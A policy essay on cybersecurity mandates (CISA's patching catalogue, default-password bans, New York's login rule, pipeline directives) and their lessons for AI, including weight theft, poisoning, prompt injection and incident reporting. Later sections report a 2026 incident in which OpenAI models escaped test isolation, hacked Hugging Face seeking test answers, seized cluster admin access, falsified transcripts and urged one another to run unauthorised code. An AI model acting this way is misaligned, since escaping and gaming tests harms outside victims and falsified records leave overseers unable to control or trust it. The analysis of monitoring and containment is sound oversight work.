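In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix certain software flaws. The order, Binding Operational Directive 22-01, created a public list of these flaws, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, with a deadline for fixing each one. CISA adds a flaw only if it has an official identification number, attackers have tried to exploit it, and a remedy exists.

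Software makers and researchers report tens of thousands of new flaws a year, and attackers use only about 5% of them. If a law required every organisation to fix every flaw within 30 days, organisations would spend most of their effort on flaws that attackers don't use. CISA's catalogue lets agencies concentrate on the few that attackers do use. In 2023 it grew by about 17 entries a month.

Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, measured the results in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024). The study covered more than a million organisations and the roughly one-fifth of the catalogue's flaws that Bitsight could detect from outside. Organisations fixed half of their listed flaws within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. On average, they fixed 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies bound by the directive were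 63% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadline.

If the 40% average is close to the rate for organisations outside the directive, agencies met about 65% of the deadlines and still missed roughly a third. Comparing listed with unlisted flaws gives weak evidence of the directive's effect, because organisations would fix notorious flaws faster anyway. Comparing agencies with other organisations gives better evidence, since everyone can read the list but only agencies have to obey it. But agencies also differ from private companies in size, budget and software, and CISA gives them other help.

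The study measures patching but not break-ins. The insurers' findings on unpatched flaws make it plausible that the directive prevented some attacks, but nobody appears to have compared break-ins at agencies before and after it.

CISA created the catalogue to support a binding order, and the agencies under that order did better than everyone else. Woods and Seymour cite the catalogue as a model of how governments can help without mandating controls, and it does work that way for private companies, which can use it as they please. But the case supports combining a mandate with good public information at least as well as it supports information alone. Information alone hasn't been enough lately. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, while the number they had to patch in 2025 rose by nearly 50%.

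The deadlines have gone out of date. In the first months, most entries allowed two weeks or six months, and from spring 2022 the usual period was three weeks. In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced this approach, partly because AI may help attackers exploit flaws sooner after a patch is released. The deadline for each flaw now depends on whether the affected machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives partial or total control. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists the deadlines as 3, 14 or 60 days, with the least dangerous flaws left until the next scheduled upgrade.

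The FBI gave private companies and other organisations similar advice in September 2026, urging them to replace quarterly updates with continuous patching according to risk (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). A three-week limit set by statute in 2022 would now be too slow for the worst flaws and needlessly strict for many others, but CISA could revise its limits without asking Congress. The change will also affect private companies that sell cloud services to the government, because FedRAMP, which authorises those services, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

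### Orders that most agencies missed

CISA had much less success with a December 2024 directive that required agencies to apply a list of security settings to their cloud software by June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies were missing at least one of these settings (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). In February 2026, 78 agencies still did not comply. The missing settings included multi-factor authentication and a block on outdated login methods.

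The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. That probably contributed, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the patching directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). The measure may also account for part of the difference, since an agency that missed one setting counts as a failure just like one that missed them all. Settings can also be harder to change than they look, because blocking an old login method may stop a payroll program from 2009 from working.

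Agencies have also been slow to meet a simpler requirement, to list their connected devices. The Government Accountability Office's *Internet of Things* (2026) examined 22 agencies that should have completed their first inventories by September 2024. Two years later, 15 had an inventory, but only seven had both maintained it and included the required details. An agency without a complete list can't check whether all its devices have safe passwords or current software. The report mentions that attackers disrupted water services in July 2026 by changing the passwords on networked controllers.

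Despite these failures, a coalition wants CISA to issue a new directive on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment (Starks, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). The auditors' findings suggest that such an order would need a way to make agencies comply.

### Default passwords and New York's login rule

Many routers and cameras used to ship with the same password, such as "admin". In 2016, malicious software called Mirai tried about 60 common factory logins across the internet and took control of hundreds of thousands of devices, which the attackers used to overwhelm websites with traffic. A different password on each device would have defeated this method.

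California's law on connected devices, in force since January 2020, requires "reasonable" security features. For a device people can log in to from outside the local network, a manufacturer can meet this vague duty with either of two named controls: a unique preset password, or a requirement that the user choose a new way to log in before first use. The UK's rules, in force since April 2024, are stricter. Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user, and manufacturers can't make them unique with a simple sequence such as "password1", "password2".

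Both rules are easy to check, since an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords. No one knows whether the rules have reduced infections, and it would be hard to find out. They cover new products, while vulnerable older devices stay in use for years. A manufacturer may also change its products worldwide to satisfy one market, which is good for security but leaves researchers without an unaffected group for comparison. The case for these bans therefore rests on how the attack works, which is reasonable here because the control removes the weakness Mirai used, costs little and has no obvious drawback.

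New York's Department of Financial Services requires multi-factor authentication at banks, insurers and other financial companies under its 2017 cybersecurity regulation. The original rule covered people who connected to a company's internal network from outside. A company could use another control if its chief information security officer approved it in writing as at least reasonably equivalent. A 2023 amendment extended the requirement, which since November 2025 has covered nearly anyone who logs in to any of a company's systems. Small firms have narrower duties.

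The department's experience before the amendment is consistent with the calculation for the 1,000 accounts. In guidance issued in December 2021, it said weak multi-factor authentication was the gap that attackers most commonly exploited at financial companies. Some firms had not required multi-factor authentication for particular applications or groups of users. Earlier that year, the department had fined National Securities Corporation, a broker, $3 million in a case where the firm had certified its compliance although multi-factor authentication was not fully in place.

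These cases show that a named control gives a regulator something definite to enforce, but they do not show that the rule reduced break-ins. The department mostly hears from companies after an incident, so to measure the rule's effect it would have to compare them with similar companies that had no incident. Researchers could better measure the effect of the 2025 extension by comparing insurance claims before and after it, with similar firms in other states as a control group.

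### Voluntary and compulsory security in hospitals

The study most directly relevant to mandates is Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014), which examined whether security spending works as well when outside pressure prompts it. It followed 2,386 US healthcare organisations and their breaches over five years (2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*).

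Kwon and Johnson used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which organisations suffer breaches. In simplified form, the model is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*aV* + *bE* + *cVE*)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline breach rate at time *t*, *V* is 1 if a hospital invested before any breach, and *E* is 1 if it was under external pressure, such as a legal requirement. A negative *a* means that early investment goes with fewer breaches. A positive *c* means that this benefit is smaller under pressure.

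Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested in response to one, and that external pressure weakened the effect of early investment. They concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones.

If *a* were −0.5 and *c* were 0.3 (both invented numbers), voluntary investment would lower the breach rate by 39%, and the same investment under pressure would lower it by only 18%. That 18% would still be an improvement for a hospital that would never have invested without the law. Opponents of mandates could cite the difference between the two figures, but the study compares compulsory with voluntary investment. A legislature deciding on a mandate needs to compare compulsory investment with what reluctant hospitals would otherwise do.

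Selection could also account for the difference. A hospital that encrypts its laptops voluntarily probably has capable managers who also train staff and install patches. If the data don't capture those habits, the estimated effect of voluntary investment will include their benefits. A legal requirement also covers hospitals without such managers, where the same encryption will appear to work less well. Differences in reporting may add to the bias, because a hospital under stricter rules may detect and disclose breaches that another would miss.

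Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that some hospitals adopt security measures symbolically and get less benefit from them than hospitals that adopt them in substance. For example, a hospital might buy monitoring software to satisfy an auditor and assign nobody to read the alerts. If legal pressure encourages symbolic adoption, that could also explain the weaker effect that Kwon and Johnson found, and it would count against mandates. A regulator could reduce the problem by testing whether the control works, such as by setting off an alert and seeing whether anyone responds.

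*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a smaller study by the same researchers, is more favourable to regulation. It used data from 243 hospitals and modelled security and compliance together, because each can affect the other. Kroll (2014), a consultancy whose survey data the study used, reports that compliance with rules such as the federal health privacy law HIPAA improved data protection among the worst hospitals, while organisations that maintained and regularly updated a security plan got far more from their investments. These results are consistent with rules mainly helping organisations that were doing very little.

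Both studies are old. Woods and Seymour discarded studies from before 2017 because threats, notably ransomware, had changed so much. The general point about reluctant adopters may still hold, but the effect sizes probably don't.

### Why forced password changes lasted so long

For decades, security rules required staff to change their passwords every 60 or 90 days so that a thief with a stolen password would lose access at the next change. This works only if the new password is hard to guess from the old one.

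In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina studied old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts whose owners had been required to change them regularly. Many people had made only a small change, such as turning "tarheels#1" into "tarheels#2". When the researchers knew an earlier password and could test guesses offline, they found the next one within seconds in about 41% of cases. They needed no more than five guesses for 17% of accounts. The study covered a single university, but the habit is common wherever people must change their passwords every few months.

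In March 2016, the FTC's chief technologist, Lorrie Cranor, urged organisations to reconsider forced password changes. The agency was still pursuing LabMD at the time, partly for not requiring them. NIST advised against requiring routine changes in 2017 and prohibited the practice in its 2025 guidelines, which still require a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password.

Other rules took longer to change. The payment card standard required people to change their passwords every 90 days until a new version appeared in 2022, and companies could follow the old version until March 2024. While the old version applied, a company that followed NIST's advice could fail its card audit. The new version still requires password changes where a password is the only protection, unless the company continuously assesses the security of its accounts.

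The password expiry rule probably lasted partly because it was easy to audit. An auditor can check the expiry setting in seconds but can't easily see how staff choose their next password. An official who removes such a requirement also takes a personal risk, because a later breach may look like the result of weaker rules. A regulator could give each required control an end date, so that it lapses unless someone produces evidence for keeping it.

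### The pipeline rules of 2021

On 8 May 2021, ransomware struck Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the US East Coast, and the company shut 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines until then. On 27 May, it issued a first emergency directive requiring operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and assess their own weaknesses.

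A second directive followed on 19 July. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), it required specified protective measures, a response plan, and a yearly outside review of each operator's network design. It also set time limits for installing patches.

Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) recounts that operators soon said many of the requirements didn't work on their systems. Dragos, which sells industrial security products, explains in *How to Implement the Revised TSA Pipeline Security Directive* that much of the embedded equipment could not easily meet the requirements. Unlike an office computer, which can restart overnight to install a patch, a controller that regulates pressure in a pipeline may have to run continuously, and its maker may need to test each update first.

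TSA loosened the patching deadlines for office systems in December 2021. Operators still sent in so many requests for workarounds and more time that they overwhelmed the agency's cybersecurity team, according to a Politico report cited by SecurityWeek. Officials had to consider exceptions operator by operator, even though a prescriptive rule is supposed to be easy to administer.

In July 2022, TSA rewrote the directive around four outcomes. Operators must separate their networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if the office system is compromised. They must also control access to critical systems, monitor them continuously, and install patches promptly according to risk. TSA (2022) described the new measures as "performance-based – rather than prescriptive".

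The label is only partly right. Under the directive, each operator writes a plan that lists its specific measures and a schedule, and TSA has to approve it. The operator must then carry out the plan and assess every year whether the measures work. This is closer to a management-based rule, because the directive doesn't set a measured level of security for every operator to reach, but the regulator's approval of the controls is an important addition. An approved plan can be as specific as the original directive while allowing a different patching schedule for each controller. Approving plans requires officials who can judge them, and the large number of requests in 2021 suggests that TSA had too few.

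Haste may explain why TSA's second directive failed, although the case is often cited as proof that prescriptive rules fail. TSA issued the directive just over ten weeks after the attack, under a power that let it skip public notice and comment. A comment period would probably have revealed the operators' objections to the patching deadlines. A slower prescriptive rule with separate requirements for office computers and industrial controllers might have worked.

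After that, TSA mostly renewed its existing directives. It has issued more than twenty for pipelines and railways since 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In November 2024, it proposed a permanent rule for about 293 operators, 115 of them in the pipeline sector, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. The rule was still not final in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's drive to reduce regulation could delay or narrow it. The rewrite made the pipeline directive more practical, but its effect on security is unknown because no one has published a comparison of break-ins under the two versions.

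### What carries over to AI

The patching directive, the bans on default passwords and New York's login rule all require an existing remedy for an attack that engineers understand. This approach carries over well to model weights, because they sit on ordinary servers. The same controls that protect a bank against stolen administrator passwords and unpatched flaws can protect those servers. A law could require multi-factor authentication for everyone with access to the weights, and patching by the dates in CISA's directive. The EU's Code of Practice already lists both kinds of control but sets no patching deadline.

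CISA's catalogue works because each entry describes a particular flaw with a remedy, but for prompt injection there is often no patch to install. A regulator could list a patched flaw such as EchoLeak, if attackers had exploited it, and require every company that runs its own copy of the affected software to update. Listing the wording of malicious prompts would be of little use, since an attacker can write a new one in a minute. Limits on what an assistant may do are closer to the default-password bans because they remove a specific opportunity for attack, but they have to suit the product.

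The results on multi-factor authentication suggest that an AI rule should specify what a control must cover as carefully as it specifies the control itself. If only a few dozen people at a frontier developer need access to the weights, covering all of them is easier than covering 1,000 accounts. A rule that every copy of the weights must be encrypted depends on a complete list of copies, though, and most of the agencies GAO examined could not keep a complete list of their devices.

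A broad rule could also repeat the mistake of the pipeline directive. If a law required multi-factor authentication on "every account" with access to model weights, it would cover accounts used by the programs and AI agents that load and test models. Software can't approve a login on a phone, so engineers protect these accounts in other ways, such as keys that expire after a few minutes and work on only one machine. Drafters who consulted engineers first would write one rule for people and another for software.

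Someone must also be responsible for the detailed requirements and able to change them quickly. CISA cut its shortest deadlines to a few days because attackers had become faster, and AI companies change their systems more often than most companies do. A statute could require prompt patching and let an agency set the number of days, with a date by which the agency must review it. Without a required review, outdated requirements can stay in place, as the password rules did.

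The statistical evidence will be hard to reproduce for AI. Insurers can compare thousands of policyholders, but there are only about five frontier developers. Suppose each has a 20% chance of a serious theft in any year, and a new rule halves it (both figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 200 developer-years of records before the rule and 200 after it. With five developers, that would take 40 years before and 40 years after, even if every theft were discovered. Regulators will have to judge controls on model weights mostly by hiring people to attack them and by collecting reports of attempted thefts, including those that caused no harm.

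## Containment after an incident and attacks on the system itself

Containment limits what an AI system can do to others, but it protects the system itself unevenly. It is the best available defence against prompt injection. It helps against the theft of model weights only if it is in place before the attempt, and it does little about poisoned training data. The shutdown power that US lawmakers proposed after OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026 would leave the models themselves exposed to attack. Other responses to the incident leave them less exposed, and EU reporting rules cover attacks on a model more clearly than attacks by one.

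### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation to prevent harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

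A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the activity. It ran as many separate agents, which shared discoveries and divided the work. About 1,200 agents played some part and 700 of them joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They obtained some private data and login details from Hugging Face. In the following days, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

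OpenAI was slow to notice the problem. One of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how much that mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, but the Attorney General of California's *COMPLAINT FOR ABATEMENT, INJUNCTION, CIVIL PENALTIES, AND OTHER EQUITABLE RELIEF*, filed against OpenAI in November, says that by the company's own account it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

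OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

### OpenAI's new safeguards

A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. It also paused some of its most advanced work. Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August.

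The company then built more isolated environments for code that models write, cut back internet access and tightened access to model weights. It now requires monitoring of a sufficiently capable model's reasoning whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

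EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises a later OpenAI statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape.

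The safeguards have already had one real test. In September, monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The monitoring worked much better than in July, but the isolation failed again. OpenAI doesn't claim that the isolation is impossible to breach.

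No law required these particular measures, and OpenAI could relax them. California's lawsuit could change that, but only for OpenAI. The state is suing under its general unfair competition and public nuisance laws and seeks civil penalties and an injunction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the state proves this, a judge could order OpenAI to keep specific safeguards in place. Such an order would probably deal mostly with isolation and monitoring, because the case concerns agents that escaped from tests.

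### A power to order shutdowns

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to use that ability.

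The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would be fairly easy to check. An inspector could ask for a test shutdown and time it, as OpenAI did when it measured its own at 35 seconds. The law would need to specify what must stop, because a developer might halt the public chatbot within seconds while copies of the model kept running in its research department.

The power to order a shutdown depends on what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read broadly, that includes an attack on a hospital by a criminal using a stolen model, since the developer would not have intended the attack. But the order would go to the developer, which has no way to switch off a copy on the criminal's computers. The same problem arises with any model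 whose weights the public can download.

A shutdown mechanism also gives attackers a new target. Anyone who forged a shutdown order, or took over the system that carries it out, could disable a service used by millions of people. A law requiring the mechanism should therefore also require the developer to authenticate each order, and perhaps to have two people approve it.

LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill in September. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter discusses models that escape human oversight and commit cybercrimes. It does not mention model theft,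 but standards for securing model weights would fit within its request.

### EFF's case for established practices

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, wants a narrower response. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) urge legislators to focus on the immediate risks that the incidents demonstrated. They argue that long-established practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in or made it less serious. They say new law should close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

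In November, McKinney and Python (2026) wrote in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that some of the world's largest technology companies had neglected basic precautions in their tests. The resulting breaches included one at an Australian healthcare system website. According to the framework, developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because they had not monitored the systems well enough.

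The evidence on monitoring supports EFF, since OpenAI owned a suitable monitor and didn't run it on these tests. The evidence on sandboxing is more mixed. OpenAI says that the agents combined previously unknown flaws, so installing every available patch would not have stopped them. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an unnamed OpenAI employee says the company cannot patch everything a creative AI might do, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit, says people should prepare for a world in which even best practices aren't good enough.

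But a company can make isolation stricter without knowing which flaw a model will find. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. She called ordinary sandboxes "notoriously insecure". A developer could run its most dangerous tests on machines with no connection to anything else. This would be less convenient, but an inspector could verify the isolation by checking the cables.

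EFF's proposed ban on "unreasonable" risks would produce the same dispute between experts that made the order against LabMD unenforceable. "Sandboxing" is also vague, since it covers anything from a setting in one program to a separate building. Legislators could keep the general duty and add a few specific ones, such as monitoring every test in which a model can run code and storing the logs where the model cannot change them.

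### The argument that containment neglects the system

These responses are open to an objection, which runs as follows:

1. A law written after an incident deals with the harm that people saw. In July 2026, they saw a model attack an outside company.
2. Such a law therefore relies on containment, which limits what a model does to others.
3. Containment does little once someone has copied the weights.
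4. If an attacker has poisoned a model, the developer may shut it down and then restore a backup with the same poison in it.
5. Containment relies on monitors, and an attacker inside the developer's systems may have reached those too.
6. Rules built on containment therefore leave the AI system itself exposed.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, though several people hold parts of it. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus complains that people are addressing AI's problems "with afterthought, rather than forethought". This is close to the claim about timing, but he is talking about AI problems in general, including child safety, rather than the neglect of attacks on models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Booth that the incident was a wake-up call about both loss of control and the laboratories' security. LawAI, an AI law think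 tank, supports the conclusion on reporting, because it criticises California's law for missing most thefts of weights. The steps about copied weights, poisoned backups and compromised monitors are inferred from how those attacks work.

EFF's advice that lawmakers focus on demonstrated risks is the best evidence that responses to an incident follow the harm people saw. The advice keeps legislators from regulating on speculation, but it will tend to favour visible incidents over hidden ones, because a theft of model weights can stay secret for years.

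### Five attacks compared

The table shows whether the argument holds for five attacks. "Before" refers to barriers that a developer sets up in advance, and "after" refers to the period after the attack has succeeded.

| Attack | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Limits on access and outgoing data make copying slower and easier to notice | Cutting the connection stops an unfinished copy | Shutting down the developer's model has no effect on the thief's copy |
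| Data poisoning | A staging area holds outside data back for screening | Monitors may see nothing unusual, because the model behaves normally most of the time | A shutdown stops the harm, but a backup may contain the same poison |
| Model tampering | Isolation makes the model file harder to reach | Comparing the file's hash with a trusted record reveals the change | A clean copy solves the problem if the intruder could not reach it |
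| Prompt injection | Limits on an assistant's actions leave the attacker little to gain | A required approval can block the harmful action | Withdrawing the assistant's access prevents more damage but does not bring back what it has sent |
| Extraction | Limits on queries slow the collection of answers | Blocking suspicious accounts interrupts it | The attacker keeps the answers already collected |

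An emergency shutdown does little to prevent the theft of model weights unless the developer has already limited how fast data can leave its systems. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a thief can send 10 billion bits per second. Copying them takes just over 13 minutes, well within the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to assess a severe alert. If outgoing data is capped at 1 million bits per second, the thief will have only about 0.02% of the file after 30 minutes.

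The objection is right once the thief has the whole file. Encryption might still keep the thief from using it, but that counts as protecting the weights, not as containment.

Poisoning is the clearest case for the objection. The company that sells software for ranking job applicants retrains its model every month and might keep the last three versions as backups. If a recruitment agency started submitting false ratings in January and the company discovered this in June, the March, April and May versions would all have been trained on them, so restoring any of the three would not undo the attack. The company would need to restore a version from before January, or remove the false ratings and retrain. To remove them, it would need records of where each rating came from, which no shutdown rule would require it to keep.

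Tampering is easier to recover from, because the developer can check the model file against its recorded hash and reinstall the original. This fails if the intruder could also replace the original and the hash, so the developer should keep both on a separate system with different administrators.

Extraction resembles theft, but the attacker takes the model's answers instead of its weights. Suppose an imitator needs 5 million answers and has 1,000 accounts, each limited to 500 queries a day. Collecting the answers takes ten days. If the developer spots the pattern and blocks every account after eight days, containment limits the loss but cannot reverse it, because the imitator still has 4 million answers, which may be enough for a slightly worse copy.

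The worry about monitors applies to all five attacks, and the July incident supports it. LawAI notes that some agents falsified their own transcripts, which are among the records an investigator would want. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster, and a human intruder with that access might be able to switch off alarms or edit logs. OpenAI's rule that output stops when the control system becomes unavailable protects against an attacker who disables that system, but not against one who leaves it running and feeds it false information. To protect against false information, the developer needs logs that go straight to a separate system, where nobody with access to the model can alter them.

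### What the objection gets wrong

Isolation that a developer sets up before an incident is prevention, though the objection treats containment mainly as a response to damage. The same barriers can also protect the model from theft, because a network that stops a model from sending data to the internet makes it harder for a thief to send out the weights. OpenAI's response to the July incident included both stricter sandboxes and tighter access to weights, which suggests that its engineers did not see containing the model and protecting it as competing goals.

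The overlap is only partial, however. A sandbox isolates the machines where a model runs code, but the weights may be stored elsewhere. OpenAI's exercise of having its own models try to escape will reveal weaknesses in the sandbox, but not whether an employee can copy the weights to a portable drive. A law that required only isolated test environments would not prevent such copying.

Prompt injection is a stronger counterexample because the best protection available against this kind of attack is containment. Filters fail against attackers who adapt, so the system has to limit what the assistant can do, as the wholesaler's approval step for new addresses does.

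The July incident is hard to classify as either an attack on an AI system or an attack by one. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure before and after they attacked Hugging Face, much as a dishonest employee might, and the EU's Code of Practice already counts AI models among possible insiders. The agents also manipulated one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but another posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it took this as permission. This closely resembles prompt injection, except that the misleading text came from another agent rather than a human attacker. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which could help against both kinds of manipulation.

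Lawmakers had addressed the theft of model weights before the break-in at Hugging Face. California's clause on unreleased weights and the EU's duty of adequate cybersecurity were both already in force. Critics can still object that the state laws set no minimum level of protection and that a shutdown power would not add one. The frontier laws offer even less protection against data poisoning and extraction.

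The objection succeeds against a law that only creates a shutdown power. It is much weaker against EFF's approach, because stricter isolation and monitoring also make some attacks on the system harder. A legislature that wanted to address both containment and attacks could require a shutdown capability and two-person approval for copying weights in the same bill. The two controls don't interfere with each other, and inspectors can test both.

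### Incident response when the model is the victim

An incident-response plan states who does what after something goes wrong. OpenAI says it is strengthening its plan with clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its new automated alerts go off when monitors flag a model's actions as misaligned or dangerous.

Those alerts are suited to catching a model that misbehaves. A company that adopted only that kind of monitoring would miss a person who logs in with a stolen password and copies the weights, because no model is involved and the monitor has no reasoning to check. Such a theft would show up in ordinary security logs, and OpenAI says it is also improving how it collects and monitors those.

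The right first step also depends on the attack. When an agent is attacking another company, the developer should stop the agent at once. When someone is copying weights, the developer should first cut outgoing connections. Shutting down the server may erase evidence in memory that the developer needs to work out which versions the thief has. After suspected poisoning, the developer should withdraw the model from service and keep the training data and every saved version unchanged. If it rolls back immediately and deletes the suspect version, it may lose the only means of finding out when the poisoning began.

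A plan written for runaway agents is most likely to fail at the restart if the system itself was attacked. After an escape, the developer can repair the barrier and run the same model again under closer watch, but after poisoning or tampering, the model itself may be the problem. Whoever approves the restart should therefore require evidence that the version is clean, such as a matching hash for a tampered file or a traced and corrected data set for a poisoned model. A regulator could require this step in a developer's plan and test it with an exercise in which an inspector announces that a batch of training data is bad and measures how long the company takes to name every model trained on it.

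### Whether anyone would have to report the attack

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. According to Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch's LawAI article on this duty, the Act borrows a definition meant for other AI products. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor a quiet theft of model weights would qualify.

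In its guidelines, the European Commission reads the duty more broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as the exfiltration of model parameters. The Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither text binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer and says it will act on its reading.

This reverses the neglect argument, because the Commission's wording easily covers an attacker who steals weights but less clearly covers a model that attacks someone else. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it covers both, since the guidelines refer to "(self-)exfiltration", which implies that a model can carry out an exfiltration as well as be the target of one. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of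 which tried to steal users' passwords.

It is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, so it is also unclear whether developers must report incidents involving them. The main model in the July incident was never meant for release, but Bastians and Herbosch think the Act covered the incident anyway because it also involved a model that OpenAI released on 9 July. If a thief copied an unreleased model and no released model was involved, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the theft.

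California's law has the opposite weakness to the Commission's guidelines, since it covers a theft of weights only if death or injury follows. After the July incident, a state executive order told officials to recommend a new definition of the incidents that developers must report. A response to an incident can also cover attacks on the system, as LawAI's proposal does. Developers would report any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, or any modification or exfiltration of them, even if no one is harmed. They would also report a model that gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own.

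The table compares these rules for the five attacks. Several entries are interpretations, because none of the texts deals with every attack by name.

| Attack | EU, on the Commission's reading | California today | California with LawAI's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Yes, if serious | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Model tampering | Probably, if serious | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes, for unreleased weights |
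| Data poisoning | Unclear if the attacker never entered the developer's systems | Only if it leads to a much larger harm | Unclear; depends on whether poisoned training counts as modifying the weights |
| Prompt injection | Only if it leads to a serious breach or harm | Only if it leads to a much larger harm | Only if it leads to another listed event or the developer considers it important |
| Extraction | Unclear, because the attacker uses the normal interface | No, in most cases | Only if the developer considers it important |

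LawAI would fill part of the remaining gap by having developers report near misses and anything else they believe matters for public safety, public health or national security. It would also let the state's emergency services office add reporting categories without waiting for the legislature, send confidential warnings to other developers with the same weakness, and investigate what happened. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years, which would help if a poisoning attack went unnoticed for a long time.

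A reporting duty has no effect on attacks that a developer never detects, and it gives the developer a reason not to look for them. LawAI therefore pairs its wider definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. "Reasonable" is another vague term, but a regulator could make part of the duty exact by requiring an alert whenever someone copies weights to an unregistered device. It could then send an inspector to make such a copy and check whether the alert goes off.
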